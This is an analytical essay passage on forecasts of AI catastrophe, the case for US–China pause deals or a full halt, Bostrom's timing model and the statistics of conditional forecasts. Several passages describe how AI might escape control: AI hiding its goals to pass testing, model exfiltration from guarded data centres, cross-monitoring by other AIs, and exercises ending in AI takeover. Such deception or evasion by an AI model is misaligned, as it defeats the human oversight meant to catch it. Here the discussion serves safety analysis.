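The authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system because they wrongly believe it is safe, probably in the first years of the deal, when they have the least experience. The second most likely is that the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo's 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but Greenblatt's figure covers only AI takeover, whereas a total catastrophe could presumably also come from a war or a power seizure.

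The team has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A at the start, and these went much better on average than the others. But in roughly two of them, the governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, so they learned little about alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another exercise, the AI was aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

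The exercises are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they provide little support for the 15%, because one of the players decides whether the AI is misaligned.

### Proposals for a full halt

*AI 2040* also sketches four alternative plans, whose letters don't match Greenblatt's. In Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the United States uses a few months of its lead over China to work on safety, and in Plan B it also tries to slow China down, for instance through sabotage. The S in Plan S stands for "shut it all down".

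Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want something like Plan S. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four courses the world could take. They consider the risk unacceptable in all but "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments first build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it. The dangers include loss of control, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule.

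Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their treaty would have no time limit, though they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help humanity build it safely.

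Kokotajlo mainly objects that Plan S probably wouldn't last, and that AI progress would then resume at full speed. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, gives two precedents in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

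Supporters of a halt think this is too pessimistic about what governments can agree to. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that countries can make deals that last for decades.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a halt lasts until researchers solve alignment, and 70% if it collapses and the race resumes. If h is the chance that the halt lasts, the overall risk is 5% × h + 70% × (1 − h). This equals 15%, Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, when h is about 85%, so someone who gives the halt that chance of lasting should consider the two plans equally safe. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should put the risk at 37.5%.

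### Why an unlikely pause barely changes the total

A pause can greatly reduce the risk in the futures where it happens and still have little effect on someone's overall p(doom). Take a 10% chance of Plan A, Kokotajlo's 15% risk if it happens, and an illustrative 60% risk if it doesn't:

0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 60% = 1.5% + 54% = 55.5%

Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 45 percentage points if it happened, but a 10% chance of it lowers the total risk by only 4.5 points. Estimates of that chance range from 5%, which gives a total risk of about 57.8%, to 20%, which gives 51%.

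Doubling the chance of Plan A from 10% to 20% would lower the total by another 4.5 points. Reducing the risk without Plan A from 60% to 55% would have the same effect. This is one reason someone could believe an international slowdown is by far the safest course and still, like Greenblatt, recommend working mostly on what companies can do without one. Halving the risk with Plan A would lower the total by only 0.75 points.

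Alexander thinks a pause is more likely. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States approached China today, and about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to one before the point of no return. The second figure is higher because it allows for a frightening AI disaster or a US government keener to negotiate.

Alexander had put p(doom) at 20% before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause removed all the risk, a 40% chance of one would reduce this to 12% (0.6 × 20%). He doesn't lower his estimate that far, partly because he expects pauses to be more common in worlds that were safer anyway and partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger. He guesses that his unrounded estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% when he allows for the possibility of one,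 and he rounds both to 20%. If the unrounded estimates were 22% and 18%, his estimate given a pause would be 12%, since 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 22% = 18%.

### Time for alignment

A pause could prevent extinction or mass death mainly by giving researchers more time to work on alignment. Alexander puts p(doom) 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

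Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short to solve alignment. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so testing could miss the most dangerous faults. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain their systems with a different design. He doubts that even ten years would be enough if people did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could solve alignment in a few years.

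The value of a pause therefore depends on which AI systems exist while it lasts. A halt at today's level avoids the danger of relying on stronger systems, but leaves most of the thinking to people. Plan A would let AI reach the level of top experts, but doesn't assume that those systems will be aligned. It would keep them in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the confined systems did and report anything suspicious to people. These precautions wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the plan requires regulators to recognise when AI is approaching the limit of what they can control.

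### Growing computing power

If chip factories keep running during a pause and the deal then collapses, the world could be in more danger than before. Computing power that doubles every year would grow 32-fold in five years. Kokotajlo worries that a resumed race would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as a race without a deal, and would therefore move much faster.

This is why Plan A requires each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The centres could contain switches that let the rival disable the chips, or they could be built in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each side's troops could shut down the other's centres without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo finds it "very plausible" that negotiators would fail to agree on which centres each side could destroy. If the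 deal collapsed and the centres were destroyed, he thinks the world would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and perhaps better off, because people would have learned more about alignment. If the centres were not destroyed, that extra knowledge would have to make up for a faster race.

### Evasion

The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and manufacturers' records show where many of the others went. A government could use the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. The plan calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, and estimates a less than 10% chance that it would both stay hidden and move fast enough.

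A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that cheating could still be worthwhile for China, because even if its secret project never succeeded, signing the deal would have slowed the United States down. The objection is strongest if the penalty for getting caught is small. Under Plan A, a cheater could lose its new data centres if discovered, but a government that expected the deal to fail anyway might take that risk. *Additional research for plan a* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

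A full halt makes a secret project more dangerous in one way, because the secret project can catch up while open projects are stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects can speed up to stay ahead, but they can't safely go very fast, since the secret project would probably copy much of their research.

Evasion also becomes easier with time. An AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today might later need only the equipment of a university laboratory, which thousands of groups could hide. Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less optimistic about a complete stop than about a slowdown, because small groups outside the two governments' control could eventually get ahead.

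### Who gains power during a pause?

A pause could also change the probability of lasting loss. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments decide which algorithms are safe and how much computing power companies may use for each purpose. A president who wanted to become a dictator could abuse these powers.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would make dictatorship less likely, which matters even to someone who doesn't worry about losing control of AI. Without an intelligence explosion, a company or government six months ahead of its rivals couldn't turn that lead into overwhelming power. If developers had to publish their training methods, they would find it harder to give an AI secret loyalties. Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single global regulator to capture. He accepts that a full halt might do even more to prevent a concentration of power.

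These protections only work while governments obey the rules. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the US government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers to do so and many voters dislike them. If it did, several competing developers would become one, and the principle of spreading AI widely would fail in the country with most of the world's computing power. A pause that lasted until dangerous AI could run on small computers might require even more intrusive enforcement. Alexander writes that stopping technical progress completely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy.

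Plan A might lower the probability of an AI takeover but leave the probability of gradual disempowerment much the same. Most people in the scenario live on a "citizens' dividend", so they depend on governments that no longer need their work, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

Plan A's successful ending is also hard to classify. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. Davidson might welcome this, but a forecaster who regards any permanent transfer of ultimate control as disempowerment would have to count some of the 85% of futures in which Plan A avoids total catastrophe as lasting losses.

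### Limited disasters and dangers from other sources

A pause would probably reduce the probability of concentrated harm less than the probability of extinction. A halt on training doesn't remove the AI that companies, hospitals and armies already use. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, the causes that LEAP's forecasters most often expected, don't require superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years. People would have more time to repair weak systems, but they would also install AI in many more of them.

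A pause would also leave people exposed to dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might reduce. Alexander uses what he calls "fake numbers" to compare these dangers with the risk from AI. For a 30-year pause, he gives a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% that it does so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that it declines "into oblivion" through social decay. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

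How much safer would AI have to become to make up for this? Suppose the risk from AI is 20% without a pause, the other dangers are constant over time, and a successful superintelligence would end them immediately. A pause then improves humanity's chances only if the risk from AI afterwards is below the figure in the last column:

| Length of pause | Chance of self-destruction during it | AI risk afterwards must be below |
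|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 17.9% |
| 10 years | 5% | 15.8% |
| 30 years | 14.3% | 6.7% |

To be worthwhile, a five-year pause needs to make AI only slightly safer, which fits Alexander's view that short pauses "seem like no-brainers". A 30-year pause has to remove two-thirds of the risk, but he still thinks it would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might make outcomes such as dictatorship less likely.

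Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without one. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 60% without a pause, a 30-year pause only has to reduce it to about 53% to offset the other dangers during that time. People who are very worried about AI can therefore accept a long pause even if they agree with Alexander about all the other dangers.

A forecast of deaths caused by AI would leave out this trade-off. If a 30-year pause reduced the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, that forecast would halve, even though humanity's overall chance of survival would fall from 80% to about 77%. To judge a pause by its effect on survival, forecasters have to include catastrophes from every cause.

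### Preventing a disaster or postponing it

A pause can lower the probability in a forecast just by delaying a disaster past the forecast's end date. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even if the delay made superintelligence no safer, it would eliminate the risk from superintelligence in a forecast that runs to the end of 2035, while hardly changing a forecast that runs to 2100.

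For a disaster D that can happen only after superintelligence arrives, the probability by a deadline is the product of two factors:

P(D by the deadline) = P(superintelligence by the deadline) × P(D by the deadline, given that it arrives by then)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives within the forecast period and a 30% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives, for a total risk of 27%. A pause that only causes delay might reduce the first probability to 40%, and a pause that only makes AI safer might reduce the second to 13.3%. Either would lower the total to 12%. But if superintelligence eventually arrives, the risk of catastrophe would still be 30% after the first pause, compared with 13.3% after the second.

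Alexander's p(doom) has no deadline, so a delay alone doesn't reduce it. He thinks a pause would mostly postpone "the moment of reckoning", perhaps for centuries, and says that p(doom) doesn't reflect that benefit. In a forecast that ends in 2100, by contrast, a disaster postponed to 2101 counts the same as one that never happens.

Christiano's deadline of ten years after powerful AI arrives avoids this problem, because a pause would move the deadline too. But his estimate has to be paired with the probability that powerful AI ever arrives. A permanent halt would prevent disasters without making powerful AI any safer, so its effect would appear only in that second probability.

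Delaying extinction can still be valuable in itself. If a pause moved extinction from 2035 to 2135, nearly everyone alive today could live out an ordinary lifespan, and more generations would be born. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on what people would give up by waiting.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom argues that people alive today could lose a great deal by waiting, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Kokotajlo compares developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, even under Plan A. Bostrom rejects that comparison and prefers to compare it to a risky operation for someone with a fatal heart condition, for whom refusing surgery is also dangerous.

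His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. If it goes well, everyone has the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

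A 3% chance of living for 1,400 years gives about the same number of years, on average, as a certain 40, but few people would regard the two as equally good. The result therefore doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. It also depends on a cure for ageing, and the limit would fall to 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his model, a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the current risk from AI is 20%, each person who dies while waiting loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 2 percentage points (0.025 × 0.8, minus a tiny amount for the extra year of ordinary life).

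The best length of wait depends on how quickly safety improves. Starting from a 20% risk, these assumptions give:

- **Safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year:** launch now, because waiting costs more than it gains.
- **It removes 20% a year:** wait about three years.
- **It removes 90% a year:** wait about 15 months, by which time little risk is left.

Bostrom finds that, across many starting risks, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, but not very slowly. The best delay is also longer if the distant future is valued less, because the extra centuries of life then count for less. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Plan A also includes a pause once AI is roughly as capable as top human experts, but that pause lasts several years and follows slower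 development.

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of a short pause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's people. The rate is this low because most people are far from old age. At this rate, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it reduced a 20% risk by only about half a percentage point. Plan A's expert-level AI could also develop new medicines during the wait, which would save some of the people Bostrom's model counts as lost.

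Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Alexander has similar worries. Such a pause might allow computing power to build up, let countries that don't take part get ahead, or calm public concern without slowing AI much. The case for a pause doesn't require that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, an idea that Semafor reports is dismissed by "accelerationists", who want AI to develop quickly. On Alexander's numbers, a 20% risk is enough to justify a short pause.

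The greatest limitation of Bostrom's argument is that it counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to consider timing from the viewpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this out to limit the paper's length. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now living, while a delay of some decades does those generations very little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from that point of view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk.

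## Does a lower risk given a pause mean that the pause lowers the risk?

If the risk is lower in futures with a pause, the pause itself could be the cause, or the worlds in which governments manage to agree on one may be safer anyway. Partly for this reason, Alexander keeps his p(doom) at 20%, even though a 40% chance of a pause that removed all the risk would seem to reduce it to 12%. In *My AI Opinions*, he explains that slower progress and more warning shots would make governments more likely to pause and alignment efforts more likely to succeed.

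Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the risk without a pause is 5% if it is easy and 35% if it is hard. The average is 20%, like Alexander's. Suppose also that governments pause in 60% of the easy worlds and 20% of the hard ones. The overall chance of a pause is still 40%, but even a pause that removed all the risk would lower the total only to 15%, because it would mostly happen where there was little risk to remove:

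0.5 × 0.4 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 35% = 1% + 14% = 15%

### Conditioning and intervening

In *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) distinguish conditioning on an event from intervening. Conditioning means looking only at the cases in which the event happens, while intervening, which they write as "do", means making it happen. P(D|pause) is therefore the ordinary conditional probability of a disaster D given a pause, whatever the reason for the pause. The interventional probability, P(D|do(pause)), is the probability of D if someone caused a pause and everything before it stayed the same.

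Their example is that ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so a police chief who sees low sales can expect less violent crime that day. But if the police closed every ice cream shop, crime would stay the same, because the weather would be just as hot.

Someone who reads that the United States and China have agreed to a pause should use the conditional probability, because the agreement is evidence about the world as well as a change to it. A government deciding whether to seek a pause needs the interventional probability.

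### Two pauses that look like the opposite of what they are

With the same easy and hard worlds, a pause that doesn't affect the risk can appear to lower it, and one that reduces the risk can appear to raise it. The table has an example of each, and the helpful pause in it cuts the risk by a third.

| | Useless pause | Helpful pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause if alignment is easy | 60% | 20% |
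| Chance of a pause if alignment is hard | 20% | 60% |
| Risk given a pause | 12.5% | 18.3% |
| Risk given no pause | 25% | 15% |
| Risk if someone brings about a pause | 20% | 13.3% |
| Risk if someone prevents a pause | 20% | 20% |

In this example, a pause has no effect on the risk, which is 5% if alignment is easy and 35% if it is hard, but pauses happen mostly when alignment is easy. Of all futures, 30% have easy alignment and a pause, and 10% have hard alignment and a pause, so alignment is easy in three-quarters of the futures with a pause. The risk given a pause is therefore 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 35% = 12.5%. Without a pause, alignment is easy in only a third of futures, and the risk is 25%. Someone who saw only the 12.5% and the 25% would conclude that a pause halves the risk.

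The helpful pause happens mostly in worlds where alignment is hard, perhaps because governments act only when AI systems start to behave alarmingly. It lowers the risk from 5% to 3.3% in easy worlds and from 35% to 23.3% in hard ones. But alignment is hard in three-quarters of the futures with a pause, so the risk in those futures is 0.25 × 3.3% + 0.75 × 23.3% = 18.3%, compared with 15% in the futures without one. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home, even in good hospitals, because they were sicker to begin with.

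The worlds that adopt the helpful pause would have had a 27.5% risk without it, 12.5 points more than the worlds that don't pause. The pause lowers their risk by 9.2 points, which still leaves it 3.3 points higher than in the worlds that don't pause. The worlds that adopt the useless pause have a risk 12.5 points lower than the worlds that don't pause, but the pause causes none of that difference.

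Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example of this kind of reversal with 700 patients. Among those who took a drug, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Yet those who took it recovered more often among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). The overall figures are misleading because most of those who took the drug were women, who recovered less often with or without it. To correct for this, Pearl and his coauthors average the results for men and women, weighted by their shares of all the patients. This gives a recovery rate of 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if nobody does.

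The same correction, called the adjustment formula, works for a pause:

P(D|do(pause)) = P(D|pause, easy) P(easy) + P(D|pause, hard) P(hard)

For the helpful pause, this is 3.3% × 0.5 + 23.3% × 0.5 = 13.3%. The conditional probability uses the same two risks but weights them by how common easy and hard alignment are among futures with a pause. The two probabilities are equal if a pause is just as likely when alignment is easy as when it is hard.

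### Milestones carry information too

Forecasts that assume a level of AI ability are ambiguous in the same way. Rapid progress could cause some of the difference between LEAP's 10% and 2% forecasts for 2100, but it would also be evidence that governments had not restrained AI companies.

Suppose that regulators are strict in half of all futures and lax in the other half, and that the risk is 1% with strict regulators and 13% with lax ones, however fast AI improves. If progress is rapid in 20% of the strict futures and 60% of the lax ones, the risk is 10% given rapid progress and 5% given slower progress. More than half of the gap in the LEAP forecasts could therefore appear even if speed did no harm. The panelists' written reasons suggest that they thought speed was harmful in itself. But they were not asked to separate the effect of speed from the effect of other conditions, such as lax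 regulation, so their forecasts can't show how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down.

Reaching a milestone can also be evidence that the risk is lower. Alexander finds today's language models "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". If AGI arrived early because models of this kind turned out to be enough, that would be evidence that developers had built a relatively safe sort of AI. The probability of catastrophe given early AGI could then be low even if the early arrival itself raised the risk by leaving little time to prepare.

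The risk can be higher given an event even if the event doesn't raise it. Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, has a market called *Conditional on the following events* on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The market probability is 45% if someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if nobody does. Hardly anyone has traded in it, so the figures are poor evidence of what forecasters believe. But a higher probability given a shutdown makes sense, because the shutdown would reveal that AI systems do seek power. This is clearly no reason for developers to leave such a system running.

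### Why prediction markets have the same problem

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless a specified condition is met. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested using pairs of these markets to advise on decisions. For example, a government could compare the estimated probability of war if it moves its troops with the probability if it doesn't. Hanson has also proposed futarchy, a form of government that would adopt whichever policies the markets favoured.

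Prices in conditional prediction markets are conditional probabilities, so they reflect both the effects of a decision and what the decision would reveal about the world. The blogger Dynomight gives an example from 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Manifold prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could have caused a launch by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into conflict. But declaring one could also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks, such as sending in tanks. A market on AI catastrophe given a pause would be just as hard to interpret, and traders couldn't collect their winnings if humanity went extinct.

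Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem would remain even if the prices alone determined the decision, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy contracts that pay $1 for heads on either coin, but the organiser flips only the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

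Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to find out about coin B should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will win. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that when a Manifold user set up this market, with the truth about coin B due to be revealed a day before the market closed, traders bid B up to about 90%. The article also calls the example artificial, because real policies seldom come with exact odds and a promise to reveal the answer just before the decision.

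In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone uses that information to decide. He would avoid this by announcing the decision time shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

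These precautions suit a company board better than governments negotiating a pause. Governments would have intelligence reports and private warnings from AI companies, and would probably not let anyone who had read them bet. Inside traders could also have the wrong incentives. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

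### Does randomising decisions cure it?

If a coin flip determines whether a pause happens, the pause is not evidence about how hard alignment is, and the conditional and interventional probabilities are the same. Dynomight suggests using a 20-sided die to apply this to prediction markets. If the die lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker can do anything, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip settles the decision. Traders make or lose money only when the decision is random, so they have a reason to bet on what the action would cause.

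Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe a decision market whose forecasts can still influence the decision. Every option must keep some chance of being chosen, and payments rise as that chance falls. For example, contracts on an option with a 1% chance pay 100 times as much if it is chosen. Because 0.01 × 100 = 1, a forecaster's expected reward is the same as in an ordinary prediction market, so forecasters have an incentive to be honest.

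People disagree about whether this would work in practice. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that making the decision at random 0.1% of the time would be enough. Critics reply that few people would study a question if there were a 99.9% chance that their bets would just be refunded. To attract them, an organiser who would normally offer a $10,000 subsidy would have to offer $10 million. The post's author answers that an insurer could provide the $10 million for little more than $10,000, since it would pay out only one time in a thousand. Alternatively, an organiser could run 1,000 markets, let people use the same money in all of them, and settle one at random. Another critic worries that someone could manipulate the market by pushing the price up with a huge bet that they would almost certainly get back.

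In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market has approved, because randomly keeping things as they are usually does less harm than randomly changing them. He says this gives good estimates only for not making the change, and estimates for making it could still be biased.

Randomising solves the problem in principle, but forecasters can't randomly decide whether the United States and China sign a treaty to pause. Even if the two governments agreed to let chance decide, they might enforce the pause less carefully than one they had chosen. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell warn about such side effects of randomising, giving the example of a drug that may work differently in people forced to take it against their religious beliefs.

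### Asking a better question

Survey organisers can't randomise a pause, but they can ask forecasters to imagine one with a specified cause. Alexander's 15% chance that a US approach to China today would lead to a well-designed pause is an estimate of this kind. Alexander imagines the Trump administration's attitude "magically changing" while the rest of the world stays the same. An ordinary conditional forecast would be about the unusual worlds in which the administration actually made such an approach, probably after several warning shots.

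The chance of success given that talks happen could easily be double the chance if the US government simply decided to negotiate. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance of a frightening AI disaster in the coming year, and that talks would succeed 40% of the time after a disaster and 10% of the time otherwise. If the government decided to negotiate whether or not there was a disaster, the chance of success would be 15%. But suppose it would actually have a 50% chance of seeking talks after a disaster and only a 5% chance otherwise. Two-thirds of the cases with talks would then follow a disaster, and the chance of success given talks would be 30%.

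Alexander's question specifies only the American decision. If China agreed, that would be evidence that its leaders were more worried about AI than outsiders had realised, so the risk of catastrophe after successful talks would again reflect both the effect of a pause and what the agreement revealed. To isolate the effect of a pause, a question would have to specify both countries' decisions. It should also specify how the pause comes about, because a war that destroyed chip factories could slow AI as much as a treaty but would bring other dangers.

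A survey could hold earlier facts fixed by asking forecasters to take the world as it is on 1 January 2030, including how hard alignment is and what governments know in secret. They would estimate the risk if a pause treaty passes its final vote by one vote, and again if it fails by one. Dynomight describes a similar idea from Hanson, a market that counts only if an election is almost tied, since the winner is then nearly random. A weakness of this comparison is that a treaty that barely passes might not last.

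Forecasters should hold fixed only what comes before the pause. If they also assumed that researchers would know the same amount about alignment in 2040 with or without a pause, they would ignore one of the main ways it could help. Similarly, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain that if a drug affects blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment gives the wrong answer about whether the drug works.

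Forecasters can be asked about common causes separately. To use the adjustment formula, they need to estimate the probability that alignment is easy, and the risk with and without a pause both if it is easy and if it is hard. They could also estimate the chance of a pause in each case, which would show how far the conditional and interventional probabilities differ. However, the number of estimates grows quickly as common causes are added. With four yes-or-no causes, such as whether alignment is hard, whether there has been a warning shot, whether AI is improving quickly and whether the two countries are hostile, there are 16 combinations and 32 risks to estimate. Dynomight is sceptical of this approach because it works only if people include every important common cause and leave out anything that the decision itself affects.

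In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* from January 2026, Alexander suggests forecasting a later forecast, which avoids having to list the causes. In his example, the Democrats would always add 3 percentage points more to economic growth than the Republicans, but an oil discovery would both raise growth and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. He proposes a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether oil was found, so the average expected prices would differ by the full 3 points.

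For the helpful pause, suppose that by the day before governments decide, everyone will know whether alignment is easy or hard. Forecasters will then put the risk at 3.3% with a pause and 5% without one if alignment is easy, or at 23.3% and 35% if it is hard. Someone predicting those forecasts today should expect averages of 13.3% with a pause and 20% without one, which are the interventional probabilities. The method fails if governments act on something that forecasters still don't know, as Alexander acknowledges for elections. A pause also has no fixed date, so a survey would have to choose one.

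Asking about both branches also helps when a forecast can change what happens. If a widely trusted forecast of a 30% risk frightened governments into a pause, the risk might fall and the forecast would be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests giving separate forecasts for each possible response. A forecaster who says 13.3% with a pause and 20% without one can be right about both, even if the numbers influence the decision. But only one of the two can be tested, because if governments pause in 2030, nobody will observe what would have happened without the pause.

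## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true, but researchers can study how people arrive at such forecasts. They have found that the form of a question can greatly change the answer. As part of the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

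### How the list of categories changes the answer

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A more detailed description of the same event therefore tends to seem more likely, which is called the *unpacking effect*. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other people estimated 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

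Experts make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%. The second group gave a total of 69% to the same possibilities, which their list split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

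In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for one to ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the average probabilities add up to 164%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and other students gave him a 21% chance of dying there, for a total of 99%.

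Surveys of AI risk often resemble the Tel Aviv experiment. In the MIT Delphi study, each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so nobody had to leave probability for the other risks on the list. Adding up estimates of extinction, lasting loss and power seizure that each come from different people could easily give too high a total, even if the categories don't overlap.

Wisniewski and co-authors found that unpacking a category into examples lowered people's probability estimates, rather than raised them, when the examples were untypical. A survey that illustrated "AI catastrophe" with a strange scenario might therefore get lower answers than one that gave no examples. Tversky and Koehler found that an event seems less likely when someone spells out the alternatives to it, so listing ways to survive should make extinction seem less likely.

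*Partition dependence* is a related problem. People who know little about a question tend to start by giving every option an equal probability, and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied how this distorts experts' probability estimates. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans in a repeat of some experiments by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Half read questions that suggested two possibilities, such as whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The other half read questions that suggested many, such as whether the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but an equal split gives Sunday a probability of 1/2 in the first and 1/7 in the second.

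| Event | Median when the wording suggests two possibilities | Median when it suggests many |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest of seven days | 24% | 15% |
| The hottest day is one of a group of five | 60% | 71% |
| One of ten candidates gets the job, given part of a reference letter | 70% | 50% |
| A business outcome with 30 possibilities | 10% | 5% |

The second row goes the other way, as expected, since five-sevenths is more than a half. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Most of the effects were weaker than in the original experiments, and one did not appear. Fox and Rottenstreich had found that 23% of people chose a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%.

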